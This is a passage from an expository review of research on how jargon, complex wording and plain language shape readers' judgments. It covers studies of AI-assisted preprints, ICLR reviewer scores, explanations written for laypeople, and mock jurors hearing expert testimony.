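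Some of the other results are weaker than they look. Oppenheimer reports a significant difference between the versions of the applications, but his test statistic (F = 2.46) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, though the correlation between complexity and the admission score (−0.24) was significant. The result for the awkward font is significant only in a one-sided test.

These experiments were also about needless complexity. Oppenheimer warns that a long word may help when it is the best one. He adds that experts find their own jargon easy to read and may take its absence to mean that the writer is an outsider.

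### Processing fluency

Oppenheimer attributes these results to processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025), in *Fluency shapes evaluations*, review evidence that people tend to like things better when those things are easy to process, and to find easily processed statements truer. Readers who struggle with a text feel the effort and think less of the author.

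The same effort can count in an author's favour if readers can blame it on something else. Oppenheimer's students could see that a page was hard to read because the printer was low on toner, and he thinks they overcorrected for this when they judged the author. Judgements also depend on what people believe difficulty means. In an experiment that Winkielman and colleagues describe, some people recalled four events from their childhood and others recalled twelve, which is harder. Those who recalled twelve judged their childhood happier if the experimenters had suggested that memories are hard to find when nothing bad happened, and less happy if they had suggested that bad times are harder to remember.

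*The virtues of opaque prose* (kitchen table math, 2013) reprints the abstract of three studies by Jeff Galak and Leif Nelson, who made texts harder to read in ways unrelated to their content. People thought more highly of the difficult texts when they believed the source wanted to inform them than when they believed it wanted to entertain them.

Different expectations could reconcile Armstrong's findings with Oppenheimer's. Management academics expect journal articles to be hard to read, so an easy-to-read conclusion may have seemed insubstantial to them. Students don't expect to struggle with an applicant's reasons for wanting to study literature, so they blamed the applicant when they did.

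But the sociology abstract doesn't fit this explanation, since people expect dissertations to be difficult too, and the simplified version still did better. Feld's economists were also reading academic papers, and they preferred the easier ones. There is little direct evidence that ease of reading caused Oppenheimer's results. If it did, the link between long words and low ratings should mostly disappear once the analysis controls for how difficult readers found the text. With the sociology abstract, it barely changed, from −0.213 to −0.196. An explanation in which difficulty can either help or hurt will fit almost any result unless experimenters measure readers' beliefs beforehand, and none of these experimenters did.

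A simpler explanation may be that readers prefer prose of about the usual difficulty for its kind. Armstrong's originals did better than both his easier and his harder versions. Oppenheimer started with an unusually wordy abstract, and students still found his simplified version fairly difficult, rating it 4.9 out of 7. Feld's editors brought students' drafts closer to what economists are used to. A proper test would give similar readers versions of one text ranging in difficulty from a children's book to the hardest journal articles.

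Fluency explains little of the effect of Eriksson's equation, because readers can skip one line of symbols and read the rest of the abstract as easily as before. They seem to have taken the equation as a sign of rigour, much as people do with a mention of the brain in a psychological explanation.

### When complex prose costs nothing

Even if complex prose annoys readers, it could be evidence of good research. Writing long, precise sentences about a difficult subject used to take time, fluent English and usually some knowledge of the subject. Economists call such a cue a costly signal. Language models now let people produce polished, complex prose with almost no effort, so it may no longer distinguish strong researchers from weak ones.

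Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before or without peer review. To find those written with AI, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and looked for the resulting word patterns in later abstracts. They measured complexity with the Flesch formula that Armstrong had used, but reversed the scale so that higher scores meant more complex writing. They also checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

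The AI-assisted papers were more complex in all three archives studied. More complex papers were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in the review scores of 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

The comparison is between papers written with and without AI in the same period, so it doesn't show whether the relationship changed after ChatGPT's release. It also doesn't show that AI caused the reversal. Researchers who let a model write their abstracts may have had weaker papers to begin with. Among the AI-assisted papers, complexity may also partly reflect how little the author edited the model's text, and authors who don't edit may be careless in other ways.

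Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but ICLR reviewers gave such papers lower scores, which suggests that the prose didn't hide the weakness well. Kusumegi and colleagues also cite Feld's experiment as earlier evidence that complex writing goes with scientific merit, although the economists in that experiment preferred papers that editors had made easier to read. Both results can be true, because better researchers may write more complex papers that might still do better in plainer prose.

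### Eight years of reviews at one conference

Reviewers may have noticed that complex prose had become easy to produce. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, examined 124,615 reviews of 32,638 papers submitted to ICLR's 2018 to 2025 rounds. The papers changed over these years as well as the reviewers, so if long words went with high scores in 2018 but not in 2025, reviewers might have lost their taste for long words, or different papers might now contain them.

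To separate changes in the papers from changes in the reviewers, Zheng used AI reviews as a fixed standard. Other researchers had already generated 81,850 of these reviews for ICLR papers from all eight years, using one family of models and one prompt, between February and April 2025. Any change over the years in what the AI reviews scored highly must therefore come from the papers. Zheng subtracted that change from the change in the human scores and attributed the remainder to the human reviewers.

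The cues came from the abstracts. Words of three or more syllables count as jargon if they belong to machine learning and as complex general vocabulary if they don't. The table shows how many standard deviations higher a paper scored when its abstract was at the 90th percentile on a cue rather than in the middle of the range, with the other cues and the abstract's length held constant.

| Cue | Rater | 2018–2020 | 2023–2025 |
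|---|---|---|---|
| Complex general vocabulary | Human reviewers | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Complex general vocabulary | Fixed AI rater | 0.109 | 0.094 |
| Jargon | Human reviewers | 0.071 | 0.002 |
| Jargon | Fixed AI rater | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Variation in sentence length | Human reviewers | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| Variation in sentence length | Fixed AI rater | −0.020 | −0.001 |

Among human reviewers, long words and jargon lost their advantage, but varied sentences kept theirs. Over the same period, complex general vocabulary in the abstracts rose by about a third. Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 lists of random words, and none showed as large a decline in advantage as the real cues. The advantage had never been large, since all the measured features of the abstracts together explained less than 2% of the variation in human scores in any year.

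In Zheng's initial analysis, reviewers seemed to have begun penalising complexity, but the penalty disappeared after controlling for other features. This is compatible with the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found at the same conference. If complexity goes with higher scores in papers written without AI and lower scores in papers written with it, the two associations could roughly cancel out when the papers are analysed together.

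The fixed rater may not separate reviewers from papers as cleanly as Zheng hopes. The link between a cue and the scores can be written as

b = t + w × q,

where t is how much a rater rewards the wording itself, q is how strongly the wording goes with a paper's real merits, and w is how much the rater notices and rewards those merits. If AI weakens q, then b falls even for reviewers whose tastes are the same as ever. Subtracting the AI's result corrects for this only if the AI has the same w as the reviewers. An AI that mostly responded to wording would keep its b while theirs fell, which is the pattern in the table. The random words can't rule this out, because they probably had little to do with merit in the first place.

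Either reviewers stopped trusting complex wording, or complex wording stopped being associated with the merits they look for. Which explanation is right matters less for the value of complex wording as a cue.

It is harder to be sure that AI caused the decline. Zheng argues that reviewers changed before the papers did, because the advantage had already gone in the 2023 round, whose papers were written before ChatGPT came out but, in Zheng's account, reviewed afterwards. But ICLR's *Dates and Deadlines* shows that the conference released those reviews in early November 2022, before ChatGPT came out on 30 November. After that, reviewers could at most have revised their scores before the discussion ended on 12 December, the date in ICLR's timetable for its organisers. The advantage had also been nearly as small in 2020, before recovering somewhat. Some of the decline must therefore be noise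 or have another cause. Who was reviewing may have changed, for example, since the number of papers in the data grew from 935 in 2018 to 11,667 in 2025.

Kusumegi and colleagues give the stronger support for the idea that complex writing loses its value once it is easy to produce. They found that complexity no longer went with success specifically in papers where AI had supplied the prose. Zheng's results are consistent with this idea but come only from abstracts at one conference. Neither study shows what reviewers now rely on instead. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will turn to authors' reputations and universities, which would undo some of the help AI gives researchers who don't write English easily.

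The fixed AI rater kept rewarding complex vocabulary after human reviewers had stopped. Its scores correlated only 0.245 with theirs, but human reviewers don't agree much better with each other, so checking overall agreement would not have revealed the difference. Zheng expects the same of any AI judge trained on old human ratings and never updated. A reward model is such a judge. If graders learn to distrust a cue, the model will keep rewarding it until someone trains it on newer ratings.

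## Technical terms in scientific explanations for laypeople

Some experiments on jargon in popular science find that technical terms make an explanation more satisfying to laypeople, while others find that the terms make a text harder to read and less persuasive. There is a similar conflict between Oppenheimer's experiments, where students thought less of writers who used needlessly long words, and Weisberg's, where readers thought more of explanations that mentioned the frontal lobes.

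### Jargon that puts readers off

Hillary Shulman, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, and her colleagues have produced much of the evidence that jargon does harm. In one of their experiments, reported in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019), 650 American adults read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half of them read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and the rest read plain versions of the same length. In the jargon version quoted in *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (Grabmeier, 2020), a surgical robot works because of "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction", while in the plain version it works because of programming that makes its movements "more precise and less shaky".

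Readers rated how easy the paragraphs were to process on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without, a difference of about 0.69 standard deviations. Half of those who read the jargon could see a term's definition by moving the mouse over it, but this made no difference to the ratings. Bullock and colleagues conclude that jargon makes reading feel difficult even when people have the means to understand it. However, nobody had to look at the definitions, and the questionnaire also asked whether the terms felt familiar, which a new word doesn't become just because it is defined.

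The evidence that jargon made the texts less persuasive is weaker. It comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. Jargon lowered the ease of reading by 0.70 points, and each additional point of ease was associated with 0.29 points less resistance to the text, so jargon would raise resistance by about 0.2 points (0.70 × 0.29). By the same method, jargon raised the perceived risk of the technologies by 0.11 points and lowered support for them by 0.08. These effects are small, and the estimates are valid only if difficulty caused the resistance. People who dislike new technology may also find it more tiresome to read about, and Bullock and colleagues concede that they can't be sure of the causal order.

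According to Grabmeier, a second paper on the same participants found that those who had read jargon were also less interested in science and felt less qualified to discuss it. Shulman's explanation is that difficult words give people the message "that they don't belong".

Readers with a strong reason to pay attention may not mind jargon. In *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) gave 393 Americans a text about COVID-19, flood risk or the government's emergency policy, with or without 20 technical terms. They ran the study in March and April 2020, when most people urgently wanted to know about the virus. Jargon made the policy text 0.74 points harder to process and the flood text 0.47 points harder, but had no significant effect on the COVID-19 text.

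The same experiment contains some evidence in favour of jargon. Among readers who found their texts equally easy, those whose text had jargon rated it 0.35 points more credible and resisted it 0.29 points less. Jargon therefore seems to have lowered the policy text's credibility by 0.22 points by making it harder to read, but raised it by 0.35 points in some other way, for a net gain of 0.13. The same calculation gives net gains of 0.19 for floods and 0.40 for COVID-19. These totals are rough, because the analysis assumes the 0.35 applies equally to all three topics. But when Shulman and Bullock write that jargon reduced persuasion for the two less urgent topics, they are describing only the loss from difficulty.

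### Why crushed candy gives off light

Cruz and Lombrozo noticed that the experiments that had found benefits from jargon used different methods from those that had found harm. In the first group, researchers mostly added jargon to poor explanations and asked how satisfying the explanations were. In the second, researchers replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete texts and asked how comprehensible the texts were. To find out which of these differences mattered, Cruz and Lombrozo ran three studies with a total of 2,204 participants.

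One of the researchers' topics was why some candy gives off sparks of light when crushed. The circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". In one jargon version, they added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. In another, they replaced plain words with jargon and kept the text short: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released".

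The complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that can be absorbed and then released as visible light. Cruz and Lombrozo also wrote versions of this explanation with jargon, as well as a "minimal" explanation that gave only part of the mechanism. They did the same for two other topics, the crystals that form in wine and a link between scented candles and bladder cancer.

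The table gives the average ratings of the plain texts on seven-point scales and how the ratings changed when the texts contained jargon. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, plain | Jargon added | Jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, plain | Jargon added | Jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | 4.25 | −0.10 (n.s.) | −0.48 |
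| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.31 | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 (n.s.) | −0.39 | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon raised satisfaction only when the explanation was circular. The gain was 0.68 points, just under 0.4 standard deviations. Adding jargon lengthened these texts from 10 to 15 words to 20 to 22, which may explain some of the gain. Length can't explain all of it, because versions that replaced plain words with jargon were as short as the plain ones and still gained 0.40 points.

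Jargon never made a text more comprehensible. In the complete explanations, adding jargon made no measurable difference to satisfaction, and substituting it for plain words lowered satisfaction. This explains much of the conflict between the earlier experiments, since Shulman's group had replaced plain words in texts that already made sense. In a *Nature* comment on the study, *Scientific jargon can be 'satisfying' — but misleading*, Rogers and Shulman (2025) credit it with "fresh insights" into the choice between technical and simple language.

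Circular explanations with added jargon were still less satisfying than plain complete ones, averaging about 3.49 compared with 4.40. This comparison is inexact because the two figures come from separate studies with different participants. A later study randomly assigned people to circular or complete explanations. Its published coefficients give initial averages of about 2.9 for plain circular texts, 3.8 for circular texts with jargon, and 4.3 for plain complete texts. By that estimate, jargon raised the ratings of circular texts by about two thirds of the difference between plain circular and plain complete texts.

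In these experiments, jargon made readers worse at telling complete explanations from circular ones, not just more lenient. The original 2008 neuroscience experiment found the same for novices, but most of the later ones did not. The materials may explain the difference, since the complete explanation of the candy gave readers a whole mechanism to judge. That explanation was also about three times as long as the circular one, so part of its advantage may have come from its length.

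### How an unknown word fills a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo attribute the results to how readers respond to gaps in an explanation. Someone who reads that candy gives off light because it is crushed can see that the link between crushing and light is missing. If the text also mentions charged leptons, the reader may not know what those are but assumes that they provide the link. The explanation then seems more complete and feels more satisfying, though the reader still couldn't say how the light arises. A complete explanation has no such gap, so jargon only makes it harder to follow.

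To test this, they asked 1,014 people to rate the gaps in explanations from 1 ("no gaps") to 7 ("many and/or large gaps"). Each person read either circular or complete explanations, one with added jargon and one without. As before, jargon raised satisfaction with the circular explanations (by 0.80 points) but not with the complete ones (−0.04, not significant). It also made the circular explanations seem to have fewer or smaller gaps, and had a weaker effect on the complete ones. This change in perceived gaps accounted for about 0.48 points of the gain in satisfaction, somewhat more than half.

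Some readers may have learned something from the jargon. Anyone who remembered from a physics class that electrons are charged leptons could correctly infer that electricity has something to do with the sparks. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore repeated the experiment with words that nobody could know, which they made by rearranging the letters of the technical terms. In the explanation of food waste in landfills, for example, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis".

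The 509 participants still found circular explanations more satisfying when they contained invented words. The gain was about 0.42 points, roughly half the gain from real jargon with the same topics and procedure. Perceived gaps in the explanations accounted for 0.32 points of it. A large part of the jargon effect therefore doesn't require the words to mean anything. The gain may have been smaller because some readers learned something from the real terms, or because the invented ones looked less convincing.

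Another study put invented words in fake social media posts. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* reprints the one about candy, which includes the claim that "when candy plotens are crushed, this can result in visible light". Each person rated only one post, but first saw two on other topics, one with jargon and one without, so that they could compare. Jargon lowered perceived gappiness by 0.44 points, and each point of gappiness went with 0.65 points less satisfaction. Multiplying the two gives a 0.29-point gain in satisfaction, and jargon had no further effect. Length can't explain the result, because the posts with and without invented words were almost equally long.

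These mediation results fit the account but don't prove it. Readers who like an explanation for some other reason may report fewer gaps because they like it, which would produce much the same results. "Satisfying" and "has no gaps" may also mean nearly the same thing to many people.

The main rival account, that jargon makes the writer seem like an expert and readers trust experts, is not enough to explain why jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon raised ratings of the source's expertise for both circular and complete explanations. If seeming more expert were enough to satisfy readers more, jargon should also have made the complete explanations more satisfying, but it didn't.

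This rules out the simplest version of the rival account. Trust in the writer may still matter, since jargon raised perceived expertise more for circular explanations than for complete ones, and readers who are given a mechanism have less need to rely on the writer. The gap-filling account also requires some trust, because a reader who thought the writer was a fraud would have no reason to assume that plotens explain anything. Cruz and Lombrozo accept that their results probably depend on readers taking the jargon to be legitimate and relevant. An experiment that attributed the same post to a chemist or to someone with no scientific training could show how much the results depend on trust in the writer.

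### Making readers notice the gap

If jargon satisfies people by hiding a gap in an explanation, it should satisfy them less once they have seen the gap. Cruz and Lombrozo tested this in two experiments in which they tried to change how incomplete the explanation seemed. This makes the experiments better evidence for the account than the mediation results.

In the first, 1,026 people rated an explanation and then spent at least 30 seconds trying to answer a question about it. For the scented candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. The complete explanations contained the answer, but the circular ones did not. Participants then rated the explanation again.

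In the second experiment, 512 people read four circular explanations, two of them with jargon. They then explained each topic in their own words and rated the original explanations again. The table gives the average satisfaction with circular explanations in both experiments, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Task | Plain, before | Plain, after | With jargon, before | With jargon, after |
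|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 2.86 | 3.05 | 3.82 | 3.59 |
| Explaining the topic | 2.83 | 2.96 | 3.91 | 3.50 |

Answering a question reduced jargon's advantage from 0.96 points to 0.55, and explaining the topic reduced it from 1.08 to 0.54. In both experiments, people also decided that the explanations with jargon had more gaps than they had first thought. For complete explanations, answering a question did not significantly change jargon's effect on satisfaction. The gap-filling account predicts all of these results.

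The account doesn't predict that plain explanations would become more satisfying, but they did, and in the first experiment this produced nearly half of the change in jargon's advantage. People may judge a poor explanation more kindly after struggling to give a better one. Ratings might also shift when people give them a second time, and neither experiment had a group that just rated everything twice. In the first experiment, people who had read jargon also got a question with jargon in it, so they may have marked the explanation down because their question was harder. In the second experiment, everyone answered the same plain question, and the drop was larger.

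Trying to explain the topic themselves reduced people's preference for circular explanations with jargon, but they still rated these about half a point higher than the same explanations in plain words.

This result can be reconciled with the studies in which reflecting on one's reasons did not reduce belief in scientific nonsense, because the tasks differed. Those studies asked people to give reasons for their judgment, and "it sounds scientific" could serve as a reason. This result came from a task in which people had to explain how candles could cause cancer, and most found the technical terms no help. In a subsample of 374 people, 78% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained none of it.

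### A prediction that failed

Reading jargon also made people more confident in their own ability to explain. Before writing their own explanation, they expected others to rate it about 0.8 points higher if they had read one with jargon. After they wrote it, the difference was only about 0.2 points.

Cruz and Lombrozo preregistered the prediction that people who had read jargon would overestimate the quality of their own explanations. They had 421 new readers rate the quality of the explanations from the subsample on a scale from 1 to 7. The prediction failed because writers generally underestimated the ratings they would get, whether or not they had read jargon. The averages below are again calculated from the published coefficients.

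| Writer | Expected before writing | Expected after writing | Readers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a plain explanation | 2.81 | 2.97 | 3.31 |
| Read jargon but left it out | 3.60 | 3.13 | 3.45 |
| Read jargon and used it | 3.91 | 3.59 | 4.23 |

The second row comes closest to the predicted overconfidence, where people expected 3.60 before writing and received 3.45. After writing their explanations, they too expected less than they got.

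When this prediction failed, Cruz and Lombrozo tested calibration another way, by correlating the ratings people expected with those they received. Before people wrote their explanations, the correlation was 0.15 among those who had read plain explanations and 0.16 among those who had read jargon and went on to use it. Among those who had read jargon but left it out, the correlation was 0.06, which was not significant, but it rose to 0.16 after they wrote. They conclude that people who read jargon but couldn't reproduce it were "uniquely uncalibrated" until they tried to explain.

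That conclusion deserves less confidence than the main results because the analysis was unplanned and all the correlations are low. A rough test of the difference between 0.06 and 0.15, treating every rating as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.08, so this group may not have been unique.

In the same study, laypeople who had read jargon and used it in their own explanations were rated 0.92 points higher by new readers than people who had read plain explanations. Those who had read jargon but left it out were not rated significantly higher than the plain group. Jargon therefore also impressed readers when other laypeople had written it, probably without understanding it. But the people who kept the jargon chose to do so, and they may have been better writers or tried harder, so the jargon alone may not explain their higher ratings.

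### When plain text makes readers too sure

Jargon can give people an illusion of understanding, but replacing it with plain language may create another illusion. *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) reported two experiments in which laypeople found easy scientific arguments more persuasive than difficult ones. They were also more confident in their own evaluation of the easy arguments and less inclined to ask an expert about them. Researchers call this the easiness effect.

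People who can follow a text about a subject may conclude that the subject is simple. A plain account of a medical study can be clear and still leave out other studies that found the opposite, and only someone who knows the field would notice. Jargon at least reminds readers that there is much they don't know.

The effect also appeared with real articles. Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, describes an experiment in which 73 Germans helped an imaginary friend judge health claims, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They read two articles from the popular press and two written for experts. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claim, felt more confident, and were less likely to say they needed an expert. The researchers, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if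 science is too easy*, suggest that simplified texts give readers the impression of "a fairly complete picture". According to the gap-filling account, jargon gives readers of a circular explanation much the same impression, though for a different reason.

Readers' existing beliefs can also matter. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, tested 43 students who firmly believed that people cause climate change. Each student read two texts that matched this belief and two that attributed climate change to natural causes. In each pair, one text was full of technical terms and the other was plain. The table shows some of the average ratings on seven-point scales.

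| Rating | Agrees with belief, plain | Agrees with belief, technical | Contradicts belief, plain | Contradicts belief, technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Confidence in own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Plain language made a clear difference only when the students already agreed with the text. When they rejected its claim, plain language did not significantly increase their agreement with the claim or their confidence in their own judgment of it. However, the sample was small, and the test of whether prior belief changed the effect of plain language on agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

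The extra agreement was also not in itself a mistake, since the texts that matched the students' beliefs correctly named methane emissions and deforestation as major causes of climate change. Greater confidence can be partly justified too. In a preregistered study with 166 people, *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth* found that plain summaries of psychological research seemed more credible than ordinary abstracts and made readers more confident about reaching a decision, but readers also understood the plain summaries more accurately. Readers can reasonably feel surer about a text when they understand more of it, as long as they remember that it is only one text.

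Attempts to remove the easiness effect have had limited success. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 people animated summaries of research. Viewers of the plain versions found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them, and a video meant to counter the bias didn't reduce it. In earlier experiments that Salzmann and colleagues review, easy texts kept their advantage even when the source lacked credibility or readers were warned that fact-checkers disputed the content.

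Larger studies cast doubt on how general the effect is. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon and asked whether they agreed with it, how certain they were, and whether they wanted to consult an expert. The researchers could not reproduce the harmful effects of plain language. Avoiding jargon made the author seem more honest and better intentioned, and no less expert.

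Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, varied how easy a summary was to read and how scientific its style was. Their 1,467 readers trusted the author and the text more when the style was scientific, but easiness made no difference to trust. Experiments that compare popular articles with expert ones may therefore mistake an effect of style for one of difficulty, since the articles differ in both. References and details of method, for instance, can make a text look scientific without making it much harder to read.

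Apart from the original two, the experiments described here that found an easiness effect had between 43 and 179 participants, while the two that didn't find it had more than a thousand each. This pattern often means that the small studies exaggerated the effect, but Fick and colleagues used a different design from the original, and Jonas and colleagues measured trust rather than readers' confidence in their own judgment.

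One large set of data does support part of the effect. In the first three studies of *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2024), jargon made readers less confident that they could decide whether a claim was correct, and more inclined to seek an expert's advice. This happened whether the explanation was circular or complete. There is therefore better evidence that plain language makes readers surer of their own judgment than that it makes them trust a text more.

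### Jargon as a reason to ask an expert

Jargon's effect on readers' confidence may be useful, because people who can't judge a scientific claim should want help from someone who can, and jargon seems to make them want it. Cruz and Lombrozo call their participants' satisfaction "inflated" because it doesn't reliably reflect the quality of the explanation, but add that it need not be irrational. A reader may treat an unknown term as a placeholder for knowledge that experts have. Most people use the word "antibody" this way, and they are right to assume that somebody knows how antibodies work.

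Other research supports the idea that people draw on what experts know when they judge their own understanding. In an experiment reported in *You Understand, So I Understand*, people rated their understanding of a scientific finding at 3.11 when told that scientists understood it and 2.70 when told that scientists did not.

This can be harmless or harmful, depending on what people do next. A patient who reads an unfamiliar term in a test result and asks a doctor about it uses the placeholder well. But someone who mistakes the experts' understanding for their own may not ask anyone. Cruz and Lombrozo worry that jargon could make people stop looking for information too early, including when they get it from language models. Their participants showed signs of both reactions, since jargon made them want an expert's advice but also made them expect to write better explanations themselves. The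 two reactions can coexist, because someone can hope to impress others by repeating a term and still doubt whether the claim is true.

The defence also works only if the term means something. Lombrozo told Horizons that jargon "can be a good cue to expertise" in many cases, and she doesn't think laypeople should distrust information merely because it contains jargon. But readers also responded to the invented words "dryholysis" and "plotens". An expert could have told them that these words were made up, but the experiments recorded only whether people said they would like to ask one.

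## Complex expert testimony before mock jurors

Jurors have to decide a case after hearing experts hired by the two sides, who often contradict each other, and they can't consult an expert of their own choosing. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 civil trials in which 86% had expert witnesses, with an average of nearly four per trial. Psychologists simulate jury decisions with mock trials, in which volunteers watch, hear or read a case and give a verdict. Most of the experiments described so far asked only for ratings, but a mock trial can test whether technical language also changes a decision.

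### The trial over PCBs

Cooper and colleagues made a one-hour film of a civil trial. A man sued a company, claiming that exposure at work to polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals, had caused his cancer. The company admitted that he had been exposed, so the only question was whether PCBs had caused his illness. Dr. Fallon, a professor of biochemistry, testified for the man, and Dr. Campbell, a professor of epidemiology, testified for the company.

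Fallon's testimony had two versions of about the same length. In the plain version, he said PCBs had caused "several different forms of liver disease" in animals. In the technical version, he said they had caused "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy in both spleen and thymus". His credentials also varied. Some jurors were told that he had degrees from prestigious universities, had written 45 articles on cancer, and edited a journal. Others were told that his degrees were from little-known institutions and that he had written far fewer articles. Campbell always had impressive credentials and spoke technically.

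The 54 mock jurors were adults from around Princeton, and a third of them had served on a real jury. Each saw one of the four versions and gave a verdict without discussing it. They also rated their confidence, and the researchers combined this rating with the verdict into a score from −9 (certain that the company should win) to +9 (certain that the man should). The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages and the total of 40 verdicts for the man.

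| Fallon's testimony | Fallon's credentials | Verdicts for the man | Average confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Impressive | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.45 |
| Technical | Modest | 10 of 16 (63%) | 1.28 |
| Plain | Impressive | 9 of 14 (64%) | 1.86 |
| Plain | Modest | 10 of 12 (83%) | 4.17 |

When Fallon used technical language, jurors sided with him more often and more confidently if he had impressive credentials. When he spoke plainly, his credentials made no significant difference, though he did slightly better with modest ones.

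The verdicts alone are weaker evidence for this than Cooper and colleagues suggest. They report a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between the first two rows, but the same test on these counts gives about 0.18. The p-value for the interaction between credentials and complexity is near 0.05, not below 0.01 as published. The ratings are more convincing. Jurors' confidence scores showed the same interaction, as did their estimates of how likely it was that PCBs had caused the cancer (p < 0.001).

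Technical language by itself hardly affected the verdicts. The man won 75% of the time when Fallon spoke technically and 73% when he spoke plainly. The jargon seems to have helped an expert with impressive credentials and hurt one with modest credentials. This suggests that the effect of jargon depends on trust in its source, a question Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments left open, although Fallon gave real evidence rather than a circular explanation.

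The comparison between plain and technical testimony has a flaw, however. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged the two versions equivalent, but in the passage that Cooper and colleagues print, disease in humans comes up only in the plain version. The comparison between credentials doesn't have this problem, because jurors heard the same words from both kinds of expert.

### From the argument to its source

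Cooper and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory of persuasion from the 1980s. People can judge a message by its arguments (central processing) or by cues such as who is speaking (peripheral processing). They judge the arguments only if they have both the motivation and the ability to do so. Otherwise they rely on cues.

A 1981 experiment shows that people rely more on the source of an argument when they lack motivation to evaluate it. Participants heard a proposal for compulsory final examinations, which supposedly came from either a national commission on higher education or a high-school class. Those who wouldn't be affected by the examinations were more persuaded by the commission, while those who would be affected responded to the quality of the arguments, regardless of the source.

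Jurors presumably want to reach the right verdict, so Cooper and colleagues assume that they lack only the ability to evaluate the testimony. This is harder to fix than a lack of motivation. Some of the students who watched the Dr. Fox lectures judged content better when they had a reason to learn, but jurors who don't know what "hepatomegaly" means won't understand it just because they are motivated.

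The jurors' scores on ten true-or-false questions about the trial don't fit this account very well. They got 7.27 right on average, with no significant difference between the versions. If technical language had stopped them from following the testimony, they should have done worse after hearing it. But the questions mostly tested memory, and a juror can remember that rats developed tumours without being able to judge what this implies about a factory worker.

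Credentials also can't explain why 11 of 12 jurors sided with the man when both experts were hard to follow, because Fallon and Campbell had equally good credentials in that version. Perhaps the jurors sympathised with a sick man from the start, and some had a reason not to side with him when his expert had a weaker record than the opposing expert.

According to the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, an experiment by the psychologist Nicholas Schweitzer found that a forensic scientist's experience seemed to influence jurors more than whether anyone had scientifically validated the method. Judges tell jurors to consider credentials, and relying on them is often reasonable. But credentials are weak evidence that a particular method works, because an examiner can have decades of experience with one that doesn't.

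### Well-paid experts who testify often

Judging testimony by its source can also make jurors less likely to believe an expert. In *Hired Gun Effect*, Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) tested this in three experiments on mock jurors in a civil case. The first varied the expert's credentials and fee. According to Vierling, in *Enhancing Credibility in the Courtroom*, the jurors accepted the plaintiff's position except when his expert had both high credentials and a very large fee.

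In the second experiment, Cooper and Neuhaus gave the expert high credentials throughout and varied his fee and how often he had testified in court. Jurors neither liked nor believed the expert who was highly paid and testified often. The third experiment compared easy testimony with testimony that was difficult to follow. High fees and frequent appearances together counted against the expert mainly when his testimony was difficult.

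Jurors who had trouble following the argument seem to have considered why the witness might be making it. If complex testimony simply made jurors easier to impress, the expensive expert should have benefited from it too. Considering the witness's motives is sensible, since a large fee is a possible motive for bias, but it can also mislead jurors, because a good scientist may be in demand as a witness for explaining things clearly.

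### Brain scans as evidence

Brain evidence can have a large effect on verdicts. David McCabe and Alan Castel had reported the effect of brain images in 2008. In *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision-Making* (2011), they and Rhodes gave 330 students a two-page summary of a murder trial. Some versions included an fMRI scan suggesting that the defendant was lying when he denied the killings. Others had incriminating results from a polygraph or from thermal imaging of his face, or no lie detection evidence.

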